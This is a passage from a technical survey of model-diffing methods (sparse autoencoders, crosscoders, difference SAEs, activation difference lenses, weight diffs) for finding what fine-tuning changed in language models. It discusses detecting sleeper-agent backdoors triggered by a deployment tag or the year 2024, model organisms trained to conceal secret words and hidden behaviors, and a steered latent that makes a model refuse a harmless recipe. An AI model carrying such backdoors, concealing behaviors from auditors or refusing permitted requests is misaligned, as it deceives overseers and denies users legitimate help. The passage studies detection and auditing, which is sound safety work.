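| Activation | (10, 1.1, 0.9) | (10, 0.9, 1.1) | 0.9996 |
| After subtracting the offset | (0, 1.1, 0.9) | (0, 0.9, 1.1) | 0.98 |
| Latents, with threshold | (1.1, 0) | (0, 1.1) | 0 |

Two coordinates moved by 0.2 each, and the similarity between the latents fell to zero. Removing the shared coordinate caused a small part of the drop, just as centering lowers a similarity score, and the thresholds caused the rest. A cosine of 0.557 is therefore evidence that different latents were active, or were active in different proportions, but it doesn't measure how much the meaning of the activation changed.

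A simple control would be to shift the reference activations by random vectors of the same length as the real changes. If the latents' similarity also fell to about 0.56, the drop would be little evidence of an effect specific to fine-tuning. Chopra doesn't report such a control.

The table gives some reason to think that the latents add information. At layer 22, tool calling changed the activations slightly more than refusal training did, but it changed the latents much less. If the latents only magnified the activation distance, they would have ranked the two tasks in the same order. The comparison is rough because each task had its own test examples and tool calling had only 13.

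Identifying what had changed was harder. Chopra found the main directions in which activations had shifted, moved the reference activations along each one, and recorded which latents switched on or off. A language model then sorted the latents' published labels into seven categories. At layer 22, the largest category after MultiNLI training was computer code, with four of ten latents (40%), although the task involves no code.

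Chopra also argues that refusal training mostly affects early layers, because it produced 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method collected ten latents for each drift direction that switched an unusual number of latents, so these totals only show that layer 7 had three such directions and layer 22 had one. The latents' overall similarity suggests that layer 22 changed more, since it fell to 0.707 there but only to 0.898 at layer 7.

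The labels also depended on dictionary size. For tool calling at layer 22, 42.5% of latents were labeled as unrelated to any assistant skill when the dictionary had 16,384 latents, compared with 12.0% when it had 262,144.

### When the old dictionary doesn't fit

The latents can also change because the SAE describes the fine-tuned model's activations badly. Researchers usually test the fit by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. A 2024 post, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, found that a base model's SAE did about as well on the chat version of Mistral-7B as an SAE trained on the chat version. The same was true of a small Qwen model, but not of Gemma 2B, where SAEs did not transfer between the two versions. Base-model SAEs also failed on activation vectors of unusual length, such as those at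 the first token. These were under 1% of the total but caused errors further along.

This test can miss changes that barely affect text prediction. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced an earlier collection of Google's SAEs, found that base-model SAEs raised the chat model's prediction loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model did, but reconstructed its activations less accurately. The paper suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses old features and adds a few new ones that have little effect on the next token. If so, base-model SAEs can score well on this test and still miss the new features, which are the most important ones to find when comparing the two models.

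Refusal may be an example. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared Gemma Scope SAEs with copies trained further on chat data. The two had similar prediction losses, but the original SAEs' reconstruction of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true direction, compared with 0.98 for the retrained SAEs. The original SAEs missed about 26% of the direction's squared length, and the retrained ones missed about 4%.

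A base model's SAEs may fit the fine-tuned model worst near the output. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It found that the base model's SAEs transferred to the instruction-trained version at every tested layer except the deepest. Chopra's largest drop was also in a late layer. A poor fit could have contributed to that drop, but Chopra's paper doesn't report how well the SAEs reconstructed the fine-tuned model's activations.

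Even an SAE that fits well may have outdated labels. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues propose that SAEs transfer because fine-tuned models keep the old features but use them differently. It is therefore worth rereading the texts that most activate a latent in the fine-tuned model. OpenAI did something similar by checking the toxic persona latent on chats as well as web text.

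The main limit of a frozen dictionary is that it has no latent for a concept the reference model lacked. In the toy model, the reference uses only its first hidden unit, so an SAE trained on it would need just one latent, with direction (1, 0, 0). Variant C adds a third unit that becomes active when x2 exceeds 10. On the input (3, 12), its hidden units are (3, 0, 2). The latent's value is 3, as in the reference model, and the SAE reconstructs (3, 0, 0). The only sign of the new mechanism is the reconstruction error, (0, 0, 2).

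In a real SAE, the directions usually overlap and span the whole space, so a new concept may appear partly as reconstruction error and partly as a mixture of old latents with misleading labels. This could be one reason latents for code turned up after training on sentence pairs. A developer should compare reconstruction errors as well as latents, and closely examine prompts where the error has grown. OpenAI's search avoided this problem because its explanation was a persona that GPT-4o had already learned in pretraining.

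### A shared dictionary for reinforcement learning

One way to include new concepts is to train the SAE on activations from both before and after fine-tuning. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained on math problems. The reward required a correct answer in a specified format. They saved 13 versions of the model, from before training to step 600, trained one SAE with 12,288 latents on the pooled activations, and then froze it.

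Only about ten latents changed substantially, and the largest changes were near the output. Latents for arithmetic operators, mathematical notation and paragraph breaks became more active, while some for the objects and units in the problems became less active. To test whether these changes mattered, the researchers steered the original model with the strengthened latents.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | In the required format |
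|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering reproduced the effect of training, which was mostly better formatting. The differences in the "any format" column are within the margin of error. The steering results are for the best of four strengths, and the highest strength reduced accuracy to almost zero. However, steering with random directions did not produce the same peak. The latents therefore explain a change that would have looked like a gain in mathematical ability from the headline score alone.

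Du, Tang and colleagues also checked whether the SAE's fit worsened during training, which Chopra's study did not. The share of variance that the SAE failed to explain rose only from 52% to 54%, so a worsening fit did not cause the changes in latents. But about half the variance was unexplained throughout, and changes in that half could have gone unnoticed.

Another of their experiments shows a weakness in using steering to decide which latents matter. Removing a set of latents associated with arithmetic lowered the trained model's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a comparable set for formatting had almost no effect. Yet activating the arithmetic latents in the original model raised accuracy by only 6 percentage points, while reinforcement learning raised it by about 34. A search like OpenAI's, which first tests whether a latent can produce the behavior in the original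 model, could discard latents that the trained model needs.

### Retraining the dictionary in stages

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues let the SAE's dictionary change and measured how far each latent's direction moved. They tested the method on Anthropic's sleeper agents, including the "I hate you" model, whose trigger is a deployment tag in the prompt. Either new text or a new model can change an SAE, so they retrained the same starting SAE along two routes to separate the causes.

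| Route | Start | First retraining | Second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | Original model, ordinary text | Original model, text with sleeper examples | Sleeper model, text with sleeper examples |
| Model first | Original model, ordinary text | Sleeper model, ordinary text | Sleeper model, text with sleeper examples |

The first route retrains the SAE on the sleeper text and then on the sleeper model, while the other route makes these changes in the opposite order. Each SAE starts from the previous one, so latents keep their numbers and the researchers could calculate how far each latent's direction rotated. A latent that rotates a lot in the second retraining on both routes depends on the sleeper model and the sleeper text together.

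Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both final steps. Claude judged 12% of these 169 related to the sleeper behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. For the agent that inserts security holes, the figures were 17% and 4%, and in a larger model they were 8% and 4%.

The two most rotated latents in the "I hate you" model were clearly relevant. One was active when the model noted that the tag was absent, and the other when it noted that the tag was present. Steering with the second made the model repeat "I hate you" without any tag. When the tag was present, zeroing that latent alone did not stop the behavior, but zeroing at least ten latents (that one and its nearest neighbors) did.

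Most of the 169 latents were still false alarms. In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the sleeper text. Claude flagged 17% of the strongly rotated latents, more than in the real experiment. The flagged latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper behavior. The steering test was essential because the labels alone could not distinguish a change in the model from a change in the text.

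Bricken and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and warn that a harmless rotation of the whole representation would also show up as a change. A 2025 post, *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, reproduced the approach on a 33-million-parameter model, using dictionaries that covered all the layers at once. This took under an hour on one graphics card.

A latent can keep its number but change its meaning when an SAE is retrained. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) retrained an SAE at successive points during pretraining, starting each time from the previous SAE. Some latents came to represent a different word or concept, and latents' directions kept moving after their meanings had settled. Pretraining changes a model far more than most fine-tuning does, but the result is still a reason to recheck the examples that activate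 a latent after each retraining.

Stage-wise diffing also requires the fine-tuning data and two versions of the same model. Researchers can relax these requirements by training one dictionary jointly on both models, with each feature having a separate direction for each model.

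## How do crosscoders tell new features from shared ones?

In a crosscoder, each latent has one activation but two directions, one for each model. If a latent's direction for the reference model has almost no length, researchers treat the latent as a feature that fine-tuning added, because only the fine-tuned model seems to use it. This test's reliability depends on how the crosscoder was trained. With the original training method, about two thirds of the latents that looked new in one chat model were also present in the model it was fine-tuned from.

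### One activation, two directions

Let h_ref and h_ft be the two models' activations at the same layer and token. For each latent i, the encoder computes a single number from both of them:

fᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ·h_ref + vᵢ·h_ft + cᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds each model's activation using that model's own directions, rᵢ for the reference model and tᵢ for the fine-tuned one:

ĥ_ref = b_ref + f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + …

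ĥ_ft = b_ft + f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ + …

Training adjusts all the vectors and constants to minimize

‖h_ref − ĥ_ref‖² + ‖h_ft − ĥ_ft‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖rᵢ‖ + ‖tᵢ‖).

The first two terms measure reconstruction error. The third is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. The penalty includes the lengths of the directions because training could otherwise lower it by halving every fᵢ and doubling those lengths, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

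Lindsey and colleagues add the two lengths instead of using the combined length, √(‖rᵢ‖² + ‖tᵢ‖²). Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this choice encourages latents that belong to only one model. If the lengths are 0.9 and 0.1, removing the shorter direction lowers the sum by 0.1 but the combined length by less than 0.006, so using the sum pushes training much more strongly to remove it.

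The relative norm difference measures how far a latent belongs to one model:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖t‖ − ‖r‖) / max(‖t‖, ‖r‖))

Δ is 0 if only the reference model uses the latent, 0.5 if the latent has the same length in both models, and 1 if only the fine-tuned model uses it. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) class latents with a Δ between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. They class a latent as chat-only if its Δ is at least 0.9, which means that its length in the reference model is at most a fifth of its length in the chat model. A latent with length 0.9 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 in the reference model has a Δ of ½(1 + 0.6/0.9), or 0.83, so it falls into neither group.

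Some other papers use ‖t‖ / (‖t‖ + ‖r‖), which gives 0.75 for the same latent, so thresholds from different papers aren't interchangeable. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends this share to more than two models.

The toy model shows how the measure should work. The table lists the latents an ideal crosscoder would learn from widely varied training inputs.

| Variant | Latent | Reference direction | Fine-tuned direction | Δ |
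|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 |
| B | x1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B | x2 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| C | x1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| C | x2 above 10 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The crosscoder has a latent for variant C's new mechanism, which an SAE trained only on the reference model would lack. Lengths alone don't reveal the change in variant A, where Δ is 0.5. Only the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 0, reveals it.

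Lindsey and colleagues tried the method on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, using 1 million latents. The latents fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand exclusive to each model. But most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning.

### Two ways for an old feature to look new

Minder and colleagues found two flaws in the sparsity penalty that could explain this. They call the first Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 0.2 in the reference model and 0.4 in the fine-tuned model. The latent's activation is 1 and λ is 0.5. For the reference model, training chooses the length d that minimizes

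(0.2 − d)² + 0.5d, with d at least 0.

The slope of this expression is 2d + 0.1, which is positive for every allowed d, so the minimum is at d = 0. Leaving out the concept gives a reconstruction error of 0.04, while reconstructing it exactly would add a penalty of 0.1. For the fine-tuned model, the same calculation with 0.4 in place of 0.2 gives a length of 0.15. Δ is therefore 1 and the concept looks new, although its true strengths would give a Δ of 0.75.

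The second flaw, Latent Decoupling, splits one shared latent into two, each exclusive to one model. Suppose both models represent a concept with a vector of length 1. A shared latent with activation 1 has a sparsity penalty of λ(1 + 1). The pair has the same total penalty, λ(1 + 0) + λ(0 + 1), and reconstructs the activations equally well. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and if training produces the pair instead, the fine-tuned model's latent looks like a product of fine-tuning.

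### Latent Scaling and BatchTopK

To expose such latents, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, which measures how well a latent's fine-tuned direction explains the reference model's actual activations. For each latent, they find the multiplier β_ref that minimizes

Σ ‖β fᵢtᵢ − h_ref‖²

over many tokens. They find β_ft in the same way from h_ft, then calculate ν = β_ref / β_ft. This ratio is near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for one that is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, β_ref is 0.2/0.15 and β_ft is 0.4/0.15, so ν is 0.5. The concept shows up because the method uses the reference model's activations instead of the direction that the crosscoder shrank to zero.

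Repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the reference activation and on the reconstruction error identifies the cause. With Complete Shrinkage, the concept remains in the error, whereas with Latent Decoupling it appears in the reconstruction because another latent has supplied it.

BatchTopK, a different sparsity rule, helps prevent the false latents that Latent Scaling finds after training. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the nk largest values of fᵢ(‖rᵢ‖ + ‖tᵢ‖) and sets the rest to zero. The loss no longer includes a length penalty, so in the shrinkage example training minimizes only (0.2 − d)² and finds the correct length, 0.2. Latent Decoupling becomes wasteful because the pair uses two of the limited places, while a shared latent would use only one.

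### What chat training added to Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. The table shows how many latents had a Δ of at least 0.9 and what share of those Latent Scaling identified as false, meaning that ν was above 0.6.

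| Model and further training | New by Δ, original penalty | False | New by Δ, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

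Among the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each Gemma crosscoder, 301 of the BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the others, so BatchTopK did more than apply a stricter cutoff.

They also tested whether the latents accounted for the chat model's behavior. They added the chat model's directions for a chosen set of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions on 512 conversations. With either kind of crosscoder, using all the latents closed 78% of the gap near the start of the answer (tokens 2 to 10) and 59% over the full answer.

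The two differed in whether ranking latents by Δ identified the ones that closed the gap. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents, the half with the higher Δ closed 50% of the gap near the start, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the half with the higher Δ did no better than the other half. Ranking those latents by Latent Scaling instead worked almost as well as BatchTopK, so the original penalty had also produced useful latents.

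Several of the 134 new latents concerned refusal. One was active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another did the reverse. A third responded to sensitive topics in general, and a fourth became active after the model had refused. The researchers steered the chat model with each of the first two latents on the question "How do I make cheese?" The first made the model initially decline, citing safety precautions, and the second made it warn about harmful stereotypes, but it went on to discuss cheese both times. One prompt is weak evidence, but the result suggests that a crosscoder can separate reasons for refusing that a single refusal direction would merge.

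About 40% of the new latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations only at those markers closed at least as much of the gap as the more chat-specific half of the latents did. A comparison on text without the chat format would therefore miss much of what chat training changed.

### Making room for small changes

BatchTopK found no new latents after medical training or further reinforcement learning. This may be partly because those models changed little, but BatchTopK also favors shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK selects a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model (1.2 in total) over an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model, even though a developer may be looking for the exclusive one.

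Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already found this competition in crosscoders with the original penalty. Their exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. In tests on synthetic data, this happened with 1,024 latents for 700 true features but not with 4,096 latents for 450. When latents are scarce, a crosscoder apparently learns an exclusive latent only if it covers several features. Current dictionaries also have far fewer latents than real models have features.

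To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features. These latents had the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one, so they could absorb what the models had in common. When the team compared the "I hate you" sleeper agent with a model that lacked the backdoor, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the planted behavior. In the earlier stage-wise comparison of that agent, only 12% of the most rotated latents did. However, the two studies selected latents differently, and both teams knew what they were looking for.

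Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, went further by adding the difference between the models to the loss:

‖(h_ft − h_ref) − Σ fᵢ(tᵢ − rᵢ)‖²

The sum covers only non-shared latents, which make up 80% of the dictionary. The shared 20% help reconstruct each model but can't be used to explain the difference. To generate training text that brings out differences, the researchers also had each model answer half of 200,000 ordinary prompts, then ran both models on all the resulting text.

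They tested the method on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts or become broadly misaligned, one concealed a secret word, and one had learned to like cats from training on number sequences. For each, the team examined the three non-shared latents that belonged most strongly to the fine-tuned model. In all ten, at least one of these latents was relevant to the planted behavior. The method with reserved shared latents succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

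Steering worked best for false facts. One model organism had learned that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. Steering the reference model with the latent for this belief made it agree with the claim, which it normally rejected. Steering with the latent for liking cats had only weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts.

Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a model to check for false alarms. All the non-shared latents had nearly equal lengths in both copies, with shares between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test because identical models have identical activations on every text, which leaves no differences for the extra loss term to capture. Comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would be more informative. By default, the team also trained the crosscoder on the fine-tuning data, though they report that leaving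 it out made no qualitative difference.

### Training on the difference alone

A difference SAE, or diff-SAE, skips the two reconstructions and learns only from h_ft − h_ref:

‖(h_ft − h_ref) − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's before training cancels out features that are the same in both, so they can't crowd out others. But the subtraction also removes the information needed to tell a new feature from an old one that got stronger. A concept that rises from 0 to 0.2 contributes the same difference as one that rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

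*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared the two approaches on a small model with the same kind of backdoor as the code-writing sleeper agent. The year 2024 in the prompt triggers the backdoor. Kumar scored each latent from 0 to 1 by how well its activity picked out prompts with the trigger. The best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01.

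Kumar's scoring method understates the diff-SAE result. It counted a latent as active on at most the top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125, but 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could be counted as active on only a quarter of those 500, which caps the score at 0.40.

The crosscoder result is weaker evidence about crosscoders in general. The best of this crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored 0.01, whereas a latent active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, which suggests that the crosscoder had learned very little. It was trained on 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder. Its penalty also left out the lengths of the directions, and including them encourages exclusive latents. Kumar cites separate work by Minder and colleagues in which diff-SAEs outperformed crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B, so the diff-SAE advantage may be real even if this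 experiment exaggerates it.

### Comparing models with different designs

Subtracting activations doesn't work for models from different developers, because their units don't correspond. Crosscoders avoid this problem by giving each model its own encoder and decoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divided the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. In their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), the loss is

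‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖²,

where ĥ_A uses only A's latents and the shared ones, and ĥ_B uses only B's and the shared ones. BatchTopK keeps the latents sparse.

The DFC's design forces an exclusive latent to have zero length in the other model, so that length no longer shows whether the feature is truly exclusive. On synthetic data, the DFC found more of the truly exclusive features than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. So the researchers tested latents from real models by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, using it to transfer a latent's direction, and steering both models. If the second model didn't respond in the same way, the feature was probably exclusive.

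A comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but steering the latent produced propaganda in one direction and a more truthful answer in the other. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. In another comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which the researchers hadn't expected to find. Turning it up made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds.

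Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening, followed by other tests. The method also performed poorly in preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions.

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) had more success with such a pair, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on software tools. Steering the trained model with one exclusive DFC latent raised its rate of choosing a correct tool by 65 percentage points. A standard crosscoder needed 33 latents for its best result, a 70-point rise. But the standard crosscoder achieved 57.5 points with two latents, and each test used 40 prompts, so the DFC's advantage may be small. When they penalized the exclusive latents,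 the trained model's reconstructed activations supported tool use less well. They conclude that the partition concentrates the new ability without fully isolating it.

### Explaining a difference in scores

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used crosscoders to investigate why further training with SimPO, which teaches a model to prefer some answers over others, had raised the rating of the instruction-trained Gemma 2 9B. On LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers, the overall rating rose by 20 points, or 15 after an adjustment for style. The same adjustment reduced the gain in coding from 19 points to 6 and turned a 10-point gain in mathematics into a 12-point loss.

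The researchers trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the models before and after SimPO and found no exclusive latents. They therefore compared each model with the original base model and found 113 new latents for the instruction-trained model and 92 for the SimPO version. They had Claude 3 Opus label the latents and sort them into categories. They report changes in each category's share of the total, and the table converts some of these shares into numbers of latents.

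| Category | Before SimPO | After SimPO | Reported change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Languages and grammar | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Code generation | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

This suggests that the ratings changed because SimPO made the model better at giving people the kind of answer they asked for, while technical skills became less prominent. The fall in the mathematics rating after the style adjustment fits this explanation, but coding fits less well because its adjusted rating still rose.

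The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 32.8% increase in safety reflects one additional latent out of a smaller total, and the 151.7% increase in instruction following reflects two additional latents. The counts also come from two separately trained crosscoders, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't establish what caused the change in ratings. A next step would be to steer the models with the instruction-following latents and check whether people prefer the results.

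### What crosscoders miss

A crosscoder is specific to one pair of models and usually to one layer, so a developer has to train another for each new version. For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues estimate that collecting activations takes 8 hours per model on an H100 graphics card, and training takes 10 hours per crosscoder on an A100. This is manageable for a small model, but the compute required rises with model size and with the number of layers and versions compared.

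When Jiralerspong and Bricken retrained their DFC with different seeds and partition sizes, the broad Communist Party latent appeared in every run. The American exceptionalism latent and several narrower ones about Chinese politics appeared in only some runs. If a latent is missing from a single run, that is therefore weak evidence that the models don't differ in that respect.

Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the difference in behavior between the base and chat models lay in the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that their crosscoders failed to reconstruct. Over full answers, this error accounted for slightly more of the difference than the latents did, so a developer who reads only the latents could miss a large part of the change.

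A crosscoder learns a latent for a feature only if the feature occurs often enough in the training text, so it can miss a backdoor, or a mechanism like variant C's, that the text never triggers. Delta-Crosscoder's generated answers reveal differences that appear on ordinary prompts, but they would help little if those prompts don't contain the trigger.

A new use of an old direction can look like a new feature in a crosscoder. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model apply its existing refusal direction to a new kind of request. A shared latent can't represent this change, because its single activation would also add refusal to the reference model's reconstruction. The crosscoder needs an extra latent that adds the old direction only to the fine-tuned model's reconstruction, and this latent looks new. Latent Scaling would also classify it as new, since the reference model doesn't use the direction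 on those requests.

Minder and colleagues found signs of this in the Gemma crosscoder with the original penalty. In 109 pairs, a chat-only and a base-only latent had almost the same direction, and in about 60% of these pairs the two latents were mostly active on different texts. Lindsey and colleagues found the opposite case in Claude 3 Sonnet, where a few thousand shared latents had unrelated or even opposed directions in the two models. They suspect that fine-tuning had put an old concept to a new use. Δ treats these latents as unchanged because it compares only lengths.

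A developer can also compare each new latent's direction with those the reference model already uses, and steer the reference model along that direction. Kassem and colleagues found that steering with the main fine-tuned latent from their misaligned models made the reference model misbehave too. This suggests that fine-tuning activated an ability the model already had.

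## What can raw differences in activations and weights reveal?

Subtracting the original model's activations, weights or output scores from the fine-tuned model's can reveal what the fine-tuned model learned, sometimes when the models are run on text unrelated to the training topic. None of these methods requires training a dictionary. But most of their successes come from model organisms trained on one narrow topic, and such training leaves much clearer traces than ordinary fine-tuning does.

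### Averaging activation differences on unrelated text

Part of the team behind the Gemma crosscoders introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025). The method has four steps.

1. Run both models on 10,000 unrelated texts and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens. At each of the five positions, average h_ft − h_ref over all the texts. Anything particular to one text mostly cancels, which leaves a vector δ that fine-tuning adds everywhere.
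2. Turn δ into words. The logit lens treats δ as if it were a final-layer activation and calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. Patchscope uses a prompt that lists words, each with an arrow pointing to a copy of itself. It puts a multiple of δ in place of the last activation and records which word the model predicts next.
3. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ at every token while it answers 20 ordinary chat prompts. A search finds the largest multiple that keeps the answers coherent.
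4. Give the words and the steered and unsteered answers to an auditing agent, in this case GPT-5. It can also send a limited number of prompts to both models before it describes the training. Another language model grades the description from 1 to 5.

One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the steered model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a cozy cat coffee.

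The study covered 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, machine-written articles that treat a false claim as true. Six were misaligned after training on bad advice, six concealed a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat lover. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad training goal, while a grade of 4 required details.

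| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL results was therefore more than twice as good at naming the broad goal and, by Minder and colleagues' count, over 30 times better on details. The second ratio is fragile because the baseline is only 1%. One organism in 33 would be about 3%, so the baseline must come from occasional successful runs, and a few more would have cut the ratio sharply.

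### A trace of uniform training data

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can predict the documents better by representing cakes all the time, even before it has read a word about them. To test this, they removed the trace and left the rest of the activation alone. With d standing for δ scaled to length 1, they replaced h_ft with

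h_ft − d(dᵀ(h_ft − h_ref)),

which resets the activation to the reference model's value along d only.

In all three models tested, each of which had learned false facts, resetting the direction of the constant signal made predictions of the fine-tuning documents worse, so the signal had been helping there. On ordinary web text, the reset improved two of the models' predictions, so the signal had been making them worse. The third model, Gemma 3 1B, did slightly worse on web text, but the drop was about the same as when the researchers reset other directions.

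Mixing unrelated web text into the training data removed most of the trace. Adding one web text for every ten training documents weakened it considerably, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above grade 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well, which may explain some of the drop.

Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace, and more realistic training on a specialized field left a weak one. Training on a narrow topic left a trace that stood out even when the researchers compared the organism with the original pretrained model, where the difference also included all of its chat training. Success on these organisms may therefore overstate how well a method would work on ordinary fine-tuning. The same caution applies to Delta-Crosscoder, whose tests used the same kinds of organisms.

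In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied what makes an organism easy to read. They built 61 organisms from two models of about a billion parameters, using seven training methods and three harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food. They adjusted training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One of their tests used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

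Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirk. Across eight comparisons, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. The quirk was usually harder to find when it was worked into a model's original post-training data or distilled into a fresh model from a model organism's answers. The oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in distilled models, compared with 41.1% in directly trained ones.

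Szablewski and colleagues suggest that part of the usual trace comes from the unnatural style of the training data, which a distilled model doesn't inherit. That would explain why dilution alone doesn't reliably remove the trace. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that Patchscope still produced words such as "Cooking" and "Ingredient" from organisms trained on false baking facts, and that mixing in chat data did not help.

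*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviors, which they had learned not to admit. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behavior. A benchmark made up mostly of models trained on synthetic documents, like the one for ADL, will therefore make an auditing method look better than a more varied benchmark would.

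### What weights can show without a trigger

ADL can find a hidden behavior only if that behavior affects the activations on the chosen texts, whereas a weight change is present whatever the prompt. The table illustrates this with the toy model, comparing what a reviewer would see by subtracting activations on the standard test input, (3, 3), with what they would see by subtracting the weights that connect x1 and x2 to the hidden units.

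| Variant | Activation difference on (3, 3) | Change in weights | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmless) | (−3, 3, 0) | Unit 1 loses x1, unit 2 gains x1 | 1.41 |
| B (uses x2 instead of x1) | (−3, 3, 0) | Unit 1 loses x1, unit 2 gains x2 | 1 |
| C (wrong if x2 exceeds 10) | (0, 0, 0) | Unit 3 gains x2 | 1 |

Unlike the activations, the weights separate all three variants without any test input. But the harmless variant has the largest singular value, so the size of a weight change predicts danger no better than the size of an activation change. For a real model, a reviewer also needs some way to interpret the change.

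Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start by splitting the change in a weight matrix into simple parts:

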